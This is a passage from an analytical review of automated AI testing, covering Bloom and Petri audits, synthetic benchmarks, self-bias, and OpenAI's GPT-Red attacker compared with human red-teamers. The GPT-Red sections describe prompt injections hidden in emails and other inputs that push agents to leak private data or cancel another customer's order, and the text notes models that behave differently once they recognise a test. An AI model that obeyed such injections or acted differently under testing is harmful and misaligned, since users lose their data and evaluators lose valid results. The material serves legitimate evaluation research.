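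Nobody knows how often a model flatters deluded users, so the researchers could not compare Bloom's rates with true ones. Instead, they gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten odd traits and tested whether Bloom could tell the altered models from the unaltered ones. It succeeded for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences. But an explicit instruction probably produces a strong version of a trait, so the experiment is weaker evidence that Bloom detects faint or rare behaviour.

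The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The comparison also favours these two judges, because the developers had refined the judging instructions in response to these two models' mistakes. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matters more for the elicitation rate than agreement on middle scores.

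The models that write and run the scenarios can also change the result. One trait was becoming ever more peppy during a conversation. The altered and unaltered models differed on this trait by about six points when most models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. When different models wrote political questions for a suite, Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the models that wrote, ran and judged the tests as well as on the target. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the settings file with every result.

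The number of conversations can also overstate how much a suite covers. A user can have Bloom invent ten scenarios and write four variations on each, for a total of 50 tests. Some scenarios nearly always bring out the behaviour and others almost never do, so the 50 results contain less information than results from 50 separate scenarios.

Both tools have changed since. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests more realistic. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to Anthropic, the new version includes Bloom and lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and software of a real deployment, because a model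 that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with human labels dates from Bloom's original release.

### Tests from a product's requirements

Companies more often want to know whether a chatbot follows their procedures. Yet most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of tasks with expected outputs. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that generates such a set from requirements in plain language. Each test has three parts:

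- a script of the customer's messages
- a list of criteria, for example that the chatbot looks up the product before it asks why the customer wants to cancel
- made-up results for the company's tools, which steer the conversation down a particular path, such as an account that turns out to be cancelled already

These criteria are much easier to judge than "deception", because a log records whether and when the chatbot used a tool. If a test fails, a model diagnoses the cause and edits the relevant part of the chatbot's prompt. The system then reruns the tests and repeats this process until they all pass or it reaches a limit.

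The researchers work for Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots, and tried PRISM on 35 of its customers' agents. PRISM wrote an average of 52 tests per agent, from 12 for the simplest to 147 for the most complex. Operators estimated that the tests covered 91% of the scenarios they would have written themselves, but this estimate was not checked against an independent list, and operators could edit the tests before use. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't account for failures that neither the operators nor the model thought of.

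Chaitanya and Gundakaram also report "99% production reliability", but this figure comes from a simulator rather than from conversations with customers. PRISM replayed its tests there every day for three weeks, and 728 of 735 runs had no failures. PRISM had already edited each prompt to pass those same tests and had kept no others in reserve, so the result shows that the chatbots behaved consistently on familiar tests. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the report that PRISM got 97% of the chatbots to pass all their tests. The one remaining chatbot should have failed every day, unless the operators removed the tests it failed, yet only seven runs had failures.

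### Valid, but easier

A more direct way to assess a model-written suite is to compare it with a human-written one that follows the same specification. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) does this for two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with facts from a passage. Both also use small edits that change what the model has to work out. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In the edited passage, only the car survives. A model that relies on surface clues will often get one version right and the other wrong.

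The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the original Wikipedia passages and had it write new questions and edits. The instructions written for human crowdworkers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers developed new ones, and one researcher checked 16 results from each promising version. The most useful change was to have the model write eight questions per passage and keep the first that passed a series of filters. In the final, larger samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid.

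In the small check, all 16 questions from the winning DROP prompt were valid. A prompt with a true validity rate of 88.7% would get a perfect score about 15% of the time, and the researchers had tried several prompts, so some decline was likely. Prompts also transferred poorly between the tests. Listing the kinds of reasoning a question might require helped on DROP, but a similar list drastically lowered validity on CondaQA.

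Sixteen researchers in natural language processing then compared human and generated items and chose the ones that followed the guidelines better. They often preferred the generated ones, but by small margins. For CondaQA questions, the generated item won 35.5% of comparisons and the human item won 32.3%. These percentages suggest there were 31 pairs, so the difference would be 11 wins to 10. For DROP questions, the generated item won 25.0% and the human item won 18.8%. For edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question, the human version won more often, 34.4% to 18.8%.

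The generated CondaQA questions' lead over the human ones grows to 53.3% against 20.0% when counting only pairs in which the generated item is clearly valid. But this filter removes bad generated items and keeps bad human ones, so it seems safer to conclude that the two sets followed the guidelines about equally well. The guidelines also leave room for disagreement, since participants considered only 58.1% of the human CondaQA questions valid, compared with 64.5% of the generated ones.

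For the test of difficulty, Gill and colleagues removed invalid generated items and collected answers from people. They kept only the generated items on which at least two of three people agreed. Five models then answered both versions:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
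| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the DROP columns measure how many words the answer shares with the expected one. By these measures, every model did better on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues name Llama-3.3-70B as the one exception to their finding, but it is an exception only in its consistency on CondaQA, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage. Llama's consistency was 51.2% on the human set and 36.4% on the generated one, while all three OpenAI models were more consistent on the generated set. The percentages are consistent with about 44 questions in each set, so Llama's drop could easily be due to chance.

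The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP, so ρ is 1. On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranks last on the human questions but first on the generated ones, and ρ is −0.3, so the generated questions would not have helped predict the human ranking. Some of this difference must be noise, since the samples were small and several models scored within a few points of each other.

Gill and colleagues attribute the lower difficulty to the simplicity of the generated items. GPT-4-Turbo followed the rules closely, whereas people interpreted them in different ways and added flair. The researchers also suspect that their step-by-step prompts and filters made the items more valid but less difficult. A filter that requires a model to confirm each item can easily have this effect. Suppose that 30 of 100 valid questions are hard, and the filter confirms 90% of the easy ones but only 40% of the hard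 ones. It keeps 63 easy questions and 12 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 30% to 16%.

However, the DROP comparison probably exaggerates the gap between human and machine authors. The people who wrote DROP could submit only questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, got wrong. Gill and colleagues deliberately used no such rule, so the rule may account for some of the human questions' extra difficulty. The human questions in the comparison were also harder than most in DROP. On a larger set of original DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3, which would reduce the gap from about 17 points to 7. The smaller sample has the advantage of using the same passages as the generated questions.

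Keeping only the generated questions that models get wrong makes a suite harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong expected answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong expected answer, and a strong model gets 95% of the other 950 right. It fails about 48 valid questions and nearly all 50 invalid ones, so about half of the filtered suite is faulty. People then have to check the answers, which is expensive: Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers. For this reason they advised against using models instead of people to write new benchmarks, at least for now. They used a version of GPT-4-Turbo from April 2024, the best model available when they started, and a newer one might write harder questions. But they also point out that better validity alone would not make the questions harder.

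### How a model can write questions it can't answer

In Gill and colleagues' tests, the writer and the target read the same passage. A writer with more information than the target can produce harder questions without having to solve anything difficult itself.

Gandhi and colleagues used this idea in BigToM, a test of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-4 filled in a template with one sentence for each element of a story. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote a sentence in which Noor sees the swap, one in which she doesn't, and what she would do in each case. A program then included some sentences and left out others to make 25 versions of each of 200 stories, or 5,000 test items. The choice of sentences determines the expected answer, so no model has to solve the item to produce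 it.

In the hardest version, the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap, and the target has to infer what she believes from what she does next. Although GPT-4 had written the stories, without a worked example it answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly only 40% of the time.

But people found these items hard too, answering 82% correctly when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had noticed the change. If they are right, some of the expected answers are disputable, and a low score partly reflects ambiguity in the items.

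Human participants also rated the quality of 200 BigToM items, along with 50 items from a crowd-written benchmark and 50 written by researchers. BigToM received the highest average rating on every question, and a statistical analysis confirmed that it was better than the crowd-written items and at least comparable to the expert-written ones. But all the rated BigToM items came from an easier version, in which the story states whether the character saw the change. The ratings show that GPT-4 can write clear tests of this easier kind, but they don't cover the version that was hard for GPT-4. About 3% of all the tests contained errors of common sense.

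A document can give the model writing the questions the same advantage. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split a document into sections and have a model list the topics in each. The model writes one question for every topic, along with the answer and a justification. The target must answer without the document, so even a simple question about a date can be difficult. An average run cost $16 with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model they used.

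The researchers took 100 passages from each of 12 existing datasets and compared models' scores on generated questions with their scores on the human-written ones. For a mix of generated questions from several writers, the model rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Models did slightly better on the generated questions.

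This seems to contradict the CondaQA result, but the two comparisons differ. The figure of 0.91 is based on averages over all the datasets, so ranking reversals on individual datasets can cancel out. The "human" questions were also partly machine-written. For example, a Llama model rewrote "What day was the game played on?" to name the game and the stadium, because the question makes no sense without the passage. For multiple-choice tests, it also wrote the incorrect answer options. Because a model helped word both sets of questions, the rankings on the two sets may agree more than they would have if the human questions had been left unchanged. The answers looked accurate, with average marks above 9.5 out of 10 for all but the smaller models that wrote questions, but a language model gave those marks and people only spot-checked the questions.

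### A check from September 2026

Bommarito's *SHELF* (2026) tested whether rankings carry over, using documents written by much newer models and human texts that no model had reworded. SHELF sets each document's label before the text is written. A program draws a subject, genre, audience and other features from lists based on Library of Congress vocabularies, and a model writes a document to match. The collection has 62,899 documents by 25 models, all from November 2025 or later. Bommarito used it to rank 24 embedding models by how well a simple classifier could identify a document's subject from their embeddings.

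Bommarito then ranked the same models on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and on records from university library catalogues. The SHELF ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.870 with the Gutenberg ranking (95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.765 with the catalogue ranking (0.43 to 0.96), so the uncertainty is large. The rankings from the two human-written collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.958. Bommarito also compared three other kinds of task, and SHELF met the pass mark of 0.6 he had set in advance on all three.

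A simple classifier, trained and tested on each collection separately, scored much higher on SHELF (0.88) than on Gutenberg (0.51) or the library records (0.56). These scores are F1, averaged over 21 subjects. One reason for the gap is that generated documents name their own subject more often. In the first 200 words, 19.1% of SHELF documents named it, compared with 6.1% of Gutenberg passages. When Bommarito deleted the words that gave the labels away, the rankings hardly changed and scores fell by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, so these words account for only a small part of the gap.

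Bommarito also tried to stop the models from writing those words. He told them to develop the subject without using the topic words as labels, which cut the share of documents containing them from 82.2% to 4.4% for one model. But topic coverage fell by 11.7 points, as rated by a judge that did not know which prompt had produced each document. The instruction had removed an easy clue but reduced validity, and Bommarito kept the original prompt.

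The models in this comparison ranged from early encoders to ones released in 2025, and preserving the order of such a mixed group is easier than separating models of similar ability. When Bommarito left out three of the weaker models, the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.93. The result may not apply to chatbots, because embedding models do not write answers and the largest one here had only 596 million parameters. Professional cataloguers have not checked a sample of the labels. SHELF supports the view that generated tests can produce a useful ranking, but its scores should not be treated as predictions of performance on real documents.

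### Does a model do better on questions it wrote?

A model that writes a test suite may have an unfair advantage if it is also tested on that suite. This is called *self-bias*. The model may choose topics and phrasing that it handles well, or it may make a mistake in an expected answer and repeat that mistake when it takes the test.

A model that repeats its own mistakes when it takes a test it wrote can outrank a better model. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets ten of the expected answers wrong. When it takes the test, it answers 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten, it repeats its mistake on eight and answers two correctly, so it scores 88. A better model answers 86 of the 90 and nine of the ten correctly, but gets no credit for those nine, so it scores 86. If the expected answers had been right, the better model would have scored 95 and the model that wrote the test 82.

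Gill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maheshwari and colleagues, which reported that models' scores are inflated on tasks they generated themselves. Gill and colleagues' own data allow a rough check. A simple measure of self-bias compares the writer's gain with everyone else's:

self-bias = (writer's score on generated items − writer's score on human items) − (average of the same difference for the other models)

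GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, scored 3.0 points higher on the generated CondaQA questions than on the human-written ones. The other four models gained 7.8 points on average, so self-bias, the difference between these gains, is −4.8 points. On DROP, GPT-4-Turbo gained 22.5 points and the other models averaged 20.4, so self-bias is +2.1. When calculated from consistency scores, self-bias is +4.7 on CondaQA and +11.5 on DROP, but the DROP difference amounts to only about six of 50 question pairs. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish a bias in either direction. People also supplied the expected answers, so GPT-4-Turbo could not have gained an advantage by repeating its own mistakes.

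Gandhi and colleagues checked for self-bias by having Claude-2 write a second set of BigToM items. GPT-4 scored about as well on these as on its own, and it beat Claude-2 on the items Claude-2 had written. In SHELF, Bommarito asked four language models to name the subjects of documents and compared each model's accuracy on texts written by its own family with its accuracy on texts written by others. The differences were +0.1, −5.3, +0.7 and +2.7 percentage points, so there was no consistent advantage. This is a weaker test because the models had written the documents to a given label and had not chosen the questions or the answers.

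A related bias can enter through the judge. When Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri conversations, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other targets were closer to theirs. Anthropic therefore averaged the scores of all five judges. Similarly, Majurski and Matuszek got their best-known result from a mix of questions by several writers. PRISM instead uses GPT-4.1 by default to write the tests, play the chatbot and judge the outcome. If GPT-4.1 misreads a requirement the same way in all three roles, the chatbot will do the wrong thing and still pass the test, unless an operator notices the mistake when editing the tests.

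## Do automated testers find more failures than human testers?

Automated testers can make far more attempts than people, so they may find more failures even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Few studies have tested both against the same target under similar conditions. Hong and colleagues gave human participants five minutes each, and Perez and colleagues reused questions that people had written for other chatbots. OpenAI made a larger comparison using GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models and described in July 2026.

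### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a kind of reinforcement learning called *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. GPT-Red mostly attempts prompt injections. The defender is an agent with an ordinary task, such as going through a user's email, and GPT-Red tries to make it do something the user wouldn't want, such as sending private data to a stranger. One round works as follows:

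1. The program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of one email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It receives the defender's response and feedback from judge models, then revises the attack and tries again.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. The program discards the practice attempts and checks that the attack follows the rules, for instance that it changes only the permitted text. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
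4. The defender does its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models.

Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, that kind no longer earns a reward, and GPT-Red has to find another. In smaller self-play experiments, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. Attackers trained against only one defender often fell into mode collapse, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the others, which suggests it had adapted to each target.

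GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it against GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

### 84% against 13%

To compare automated testers with people, OpenAI built a replica of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest in detail. Over about three weeks in late 2025, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

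OpenAI, which developed GPT-Red, reports in its announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) that the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

The human and automated testers did not have the same number of attempts or the same amount of time. Excluding duplicates, the human contestants made 271,588 attempts, an average of about 585 each. The 50 most active people accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, which works out to an average of nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the rest. But the contestants spread their attempts over 13 models, and GPT-5.1, which was included only in the second of the two main waves, received the fewest.

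In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how long GPT-Red ran or how many attempts it made. Wallace and colleagues do report that it succeeded more often when it could make more trial attacks, and that it tended to make more of them than GPT-5.5 did with the same tools. Even a count of its requests might understate its attempts, because GPT-Red can write programs that test several attacks at once. In one example from another kind of task, a single program tested five variants five times each.

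The 13% figure for humans is also puzzling, because the contest's own data show it can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark of successful attacks, with at most nine per scenario for each model. It includes 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply only 108, so people must have succeeded in at least 13, which is 32% even if GPT-5.1 faced all 41 scenarios.

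Wallace and colleagues say they took a dataset of scenarios with human-written attacks, removed each attack, had a model write a new one, and compared average success rates. The 13% may instead be the share of the human-written attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. In Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, only 109 of 2,679 attacks came from successes against GPT-5.1, and the rest came from successes against other models. If OpenAI used that benchmark, people had written most of their attacks for other models, while GPT-Red could tailor every attack to GPT-5.1.

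This would also help explain why GPT-5.5, with a single attempt and no feedback, did about as well as the human testers. Its success rate rose significantly when it could first practice on the target, and GPT-Red's was much higher still. Such practice therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead over the human testers. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, who calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". GPT-Red may also have met GPT-5.1 during training, whereas the contest hid the models' names from participants.

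The 71-point gap is too large to dismiss, and GPT-Red is clearly a strong tester when it has a definite goal and can practise. But the comparison doesn't show that it would beat skilled people given the same target, feedback and number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues say the result does not show that GPT-Red is universally better, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

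OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack, but people found it too. Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy of the same name among the 27 they identified in the contest, where it had the highest success rate, 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call their discovery independent and mention another research team that made it at about the same time. The discovery is good evidence that self-play can lead to sophisticated attacks, but weaker evidence that it leads to attacks people wouldn't think of.

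In two further tests, GPT-Red attacked working systems, but no human testers did the same for comparison. The first target was an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order. In the second test, it tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easier scenarios but got stuck on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress.

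### A low failure rate against a familiar tester

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the new model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model and tries to override the developer's instructions, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. The 84% figure is for instructions hidden in other material, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. On the replica of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts.

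A low failure rate against a tester that took part in the training is weak evidence of how the model will do against other testers. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses. Tester A can exploit 60 of them, and tester B can exploit 50, including 30 that A can also exploit. The developer trains the model on A's attacks, which removes 59 of the 60 weaknesses A could exploit, including all 30 it shared with B. The model now looks almost perfect when A tests it, but B can still exploit 20 weaknesses. How much the training helped against B depends on how many weaknesses both testers could exploit, which can't be determined from A's results.

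The failure rate varies widely even among attacks from OpenAI's own testers. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of attacks from a training run that had specialized in one strong class of attack, about 80 times the headline rate. GPT-Red had finished training before it faced GPT-5.6, so a successor trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red could not. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger successors.

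OpenAI measured the 0.05% in environments not used in training, so GPT-5.6 can't have just memorized the right responses to particular tasks. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and left out coding agents entirely. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks on these tests. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests.

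The held-out tests show that the training helps with new tasks and stronger attacks. But GPT-Red apparently wrote these attacks too, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the training works against a tester with different habits. People wrote the attacks in the 2025 contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all but one, which the researchers checked and considered misgraded. However, the contestants had written their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Adapting attacks made a large difference against Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained Llama 2.

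Letting people attack GPT-5.6 from scratch would be a better test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the contest between early 2026 and August, so the organizers already have a suitable setup.

Two points count in OpenAI's favour. It tested the models without the additional safeguards in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often. It also checked whether GPT-5.6's safety gains came from refusing legitimate requests or from being less capable, and reports that they did not.

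### People who write programs to do the testing

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared people who used programs with people who worked by hand. Their data come from Crucible, a platform run by their employer, Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break some other rule. In the 400 days to March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

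These rates count pairs of one user and one challenge, so a user who solves a challenge after 500 failures counts as one success out of one. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The paper states that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but this figure matches the share of pairs (347 out of about 6,627). Someone who used a program on one challenge and worked by hand on four others contributes one automated pair and four manual ones.

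In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user also worked by hand. These mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. A person chose what each program tried, so the results don't show how an automated tester does on its own.

The larger problem is self-selection, since users chose whether to automate. Those who write a program for a puzzle are probably more skilled and determined than those who don't. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41% never solved a challenge, so the manual group must include many people who tried briefly and left.

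The method of labelling sessions adds to this problem. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious ones. Someone who gives up after three tries therefore usually counts as a manual failure, even if they would have written a program had they continued.

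Automated sessions also involved more attempts, though it is unclear how many more. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. But at the automated average, the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is correct, subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 70 per automated session, about nine times the manual average.

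Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, which may exaggerate the advantage of automation. But differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the overall gap. The paper gives success rates for each challenge, and if manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. The gap must therefore come from differences in skill, persistence or the use of a program, and these data can't separate them. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without a program.

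Manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The researchers point out that this comparison is biased, because people solve the easiest challenges by hand before they would think of writing a program.

### What a fair comparison must fix

Other evidence favours people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, human testers collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. However, more than 500 people took part, and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. An automated search using 500 different methods might have done better too. The study also came out nine months before GPT-Red.

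A fair comparison must specify how skilled the human testers are. In the prompt-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the five families, a single person wrote every attack. The average participant is therefore a poor guide to what the best can do. But if researchers pick the best of 464 people after seeing the results, they should also run the automated tester many times and use its best result.

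Both sides also need the same target, the same information about it and the same chance to practise. The number of attempts matters just as much, because more attempts can only increase the number of scenarios broken, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. In the contest, people succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Researchers can either give both sides the same number of attempts or show how success grows with the number of attempts.

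Equal attempts may be unfair to a machine, though, since cheap attempts are its main advantage. Researchers could compare the two sides at equal cost or over equal time instead. The contest's prizes came to about $4.60 per successful attack, but this ignores the organizers' costs and the hours that participants worked without winning anything. For a trained tester, the cost per attack is

F/n + c

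where F is the cost of training, n is the number of attacks it produces and c is the cost of running it for one attack. If F is large, the tester is expensive for a single evaluation but may be cheap for a developer who needs a million attacks as training data. OpenAI has compared GPT-Red's training compute with that of its other models but has not given a price.

Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a separate failure. In describing its red teaming with people and models, OpenAI distinguishes an issue from examples of it and from the attacks that elicit it. The largest family of attacks in the contest had 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. It could count as 63 successes, 21 broken scenarios or one weakness. The same people should group the failures found by human and automated testers, without knowing who found them. Even then, a contest with a fixed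 list of scenarios can't show which side would think of harms not on the list.

Suppose a small team of experts and an automated tester attack the same agent in the same 50 scenarios. The experts make 400 attempts for $8,000, and the automated tester makes 20,000 for $1,000. Reviewers then read all the successful attacks and group those that exploit the same weakness.

| Measure | Experts | Automated tester | Winner |
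|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 40 | 1,000 | Automated tester |
| Successes per attempt | 10% | 5% | Experts |
| Scenarios broken, out of 50 | 25 | 40 | Automated tester |
| Distinct weaknesses | 16 | 10 | Experts |
| Distinct weaknesses per $1,000 | 2 | 10 | Automated tester |

The automated tester finds a few weaknesses and exploits them in most of the scenarios, while the experts find more weaknesses but don't have time to try each one in every scenario. The automated tester's 1,000 attacks would be more useful to a developer for training a model, and the experts' attacks for learning what to repair.

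The last row's rate of ten weaknesses per $1,000 could mislead a developer with $8,000 to spend. The automated tester may have found all the weaknesses it can after the first $1,000. If so, another $7,000 would pay for 140,000 more attempts and perhaps 7,000 more successes, but these would all exploit the same ten weaknesses rather than the 80 expected from that rate.

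## Which failures do automatically generated tests miss, and why?

The results of an automated search list the failures it found and give little idea of what it missed. For a test case to reveal a failure, the proposer model must write an input that can trigger it, the target model must fail on that input during the test, and the judge must recognise the failure. If these steps have probabilities w, t and j, the chance that a suite of N independent test cases reveals the failure at least once is

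1 − (1 − w · t · j)ᴺ

More test cases can make up for a small probability but not for a zero.

A health chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose when parents call a children's medicine by a local nickname. Testers could miss this failure for several reasons. One involves the *threat model*, the list of harms, attackers and settings that a test is meant to cover.

| Cause | How the tests miss the dangerous dose |
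|---|---|
| The threat model omits the harm | Nobody asked for tests about medicines |
| The proposer rarely or never writes the trigger | It uses only the official names of medicines |
| The format excludes the trigger | Parents use the nickname in Swahili, and every test is in English |
| The judge doesn't recognise the failure | It doesn't know the nickname, so the dose looks normal |
| The models share a blind spot | The target and the judge both take the nickname for a weaker medicine |
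| The target recognises the test | It gives careful advice in tests and a dangerous dose in real use |

### Inputs that the proposer rarely writes

Suppose the target always gives the wrong dose when the input contains the nickname and the judge always detects the error, so only w matters. If the proposer writes the nickname once in 100,000 inputs, a suite of 10,000 misses the failure with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 300,000 inputs, or about 600,000 if the judge detected only half of the wrong doses.

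Parents may write the nickname far more often than the proposer does. If they write it once in 10,000 queries, a chatbot that had passed its tests could give bad advice about 1,000 times in ten million queries. A proposer that used the nickname as often as parents do would have a 63% chance of including it in a suite of 10,000 prompts, but if the proposer never writes it, a larger suite does not help.

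Other failures are rare in real use too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million real conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

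A proposer may write some inputs too rarely because language models tend to produce the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models write 50 metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river. They also collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and compared the responses' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings match. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, so adding a second proposer may bring less variety than hoped.

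Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared the figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human responses for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people who answered the same prompts, and reports that the effect is present across languages in general.

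When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 responses mentioned a river. But the responses contained 37 different comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Of the 37, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. This suggests that asking a proposer for a list of alternatives may produce ideas it would otherwise almost never write. Changing the prompt also reliably increased variety. Neither group studied test inputs, but if proposers behave the same way with them, many missing inputs are rare rather than impossible, and better prompts or larger suites would find some of them.

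### Languages and settings that the format leaves out

Most of the tests described so far consist of a single message in English. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tests longer conversations and other languages with MM-ART, a method developed at Amazon. A proposer model reads five human-written opening messages about one of seven kinds of harm and writes more of them. Another model then continues each conversation for five turns. The program translates the tester's messages into one of six other languages, and the replies back into English for the judge.

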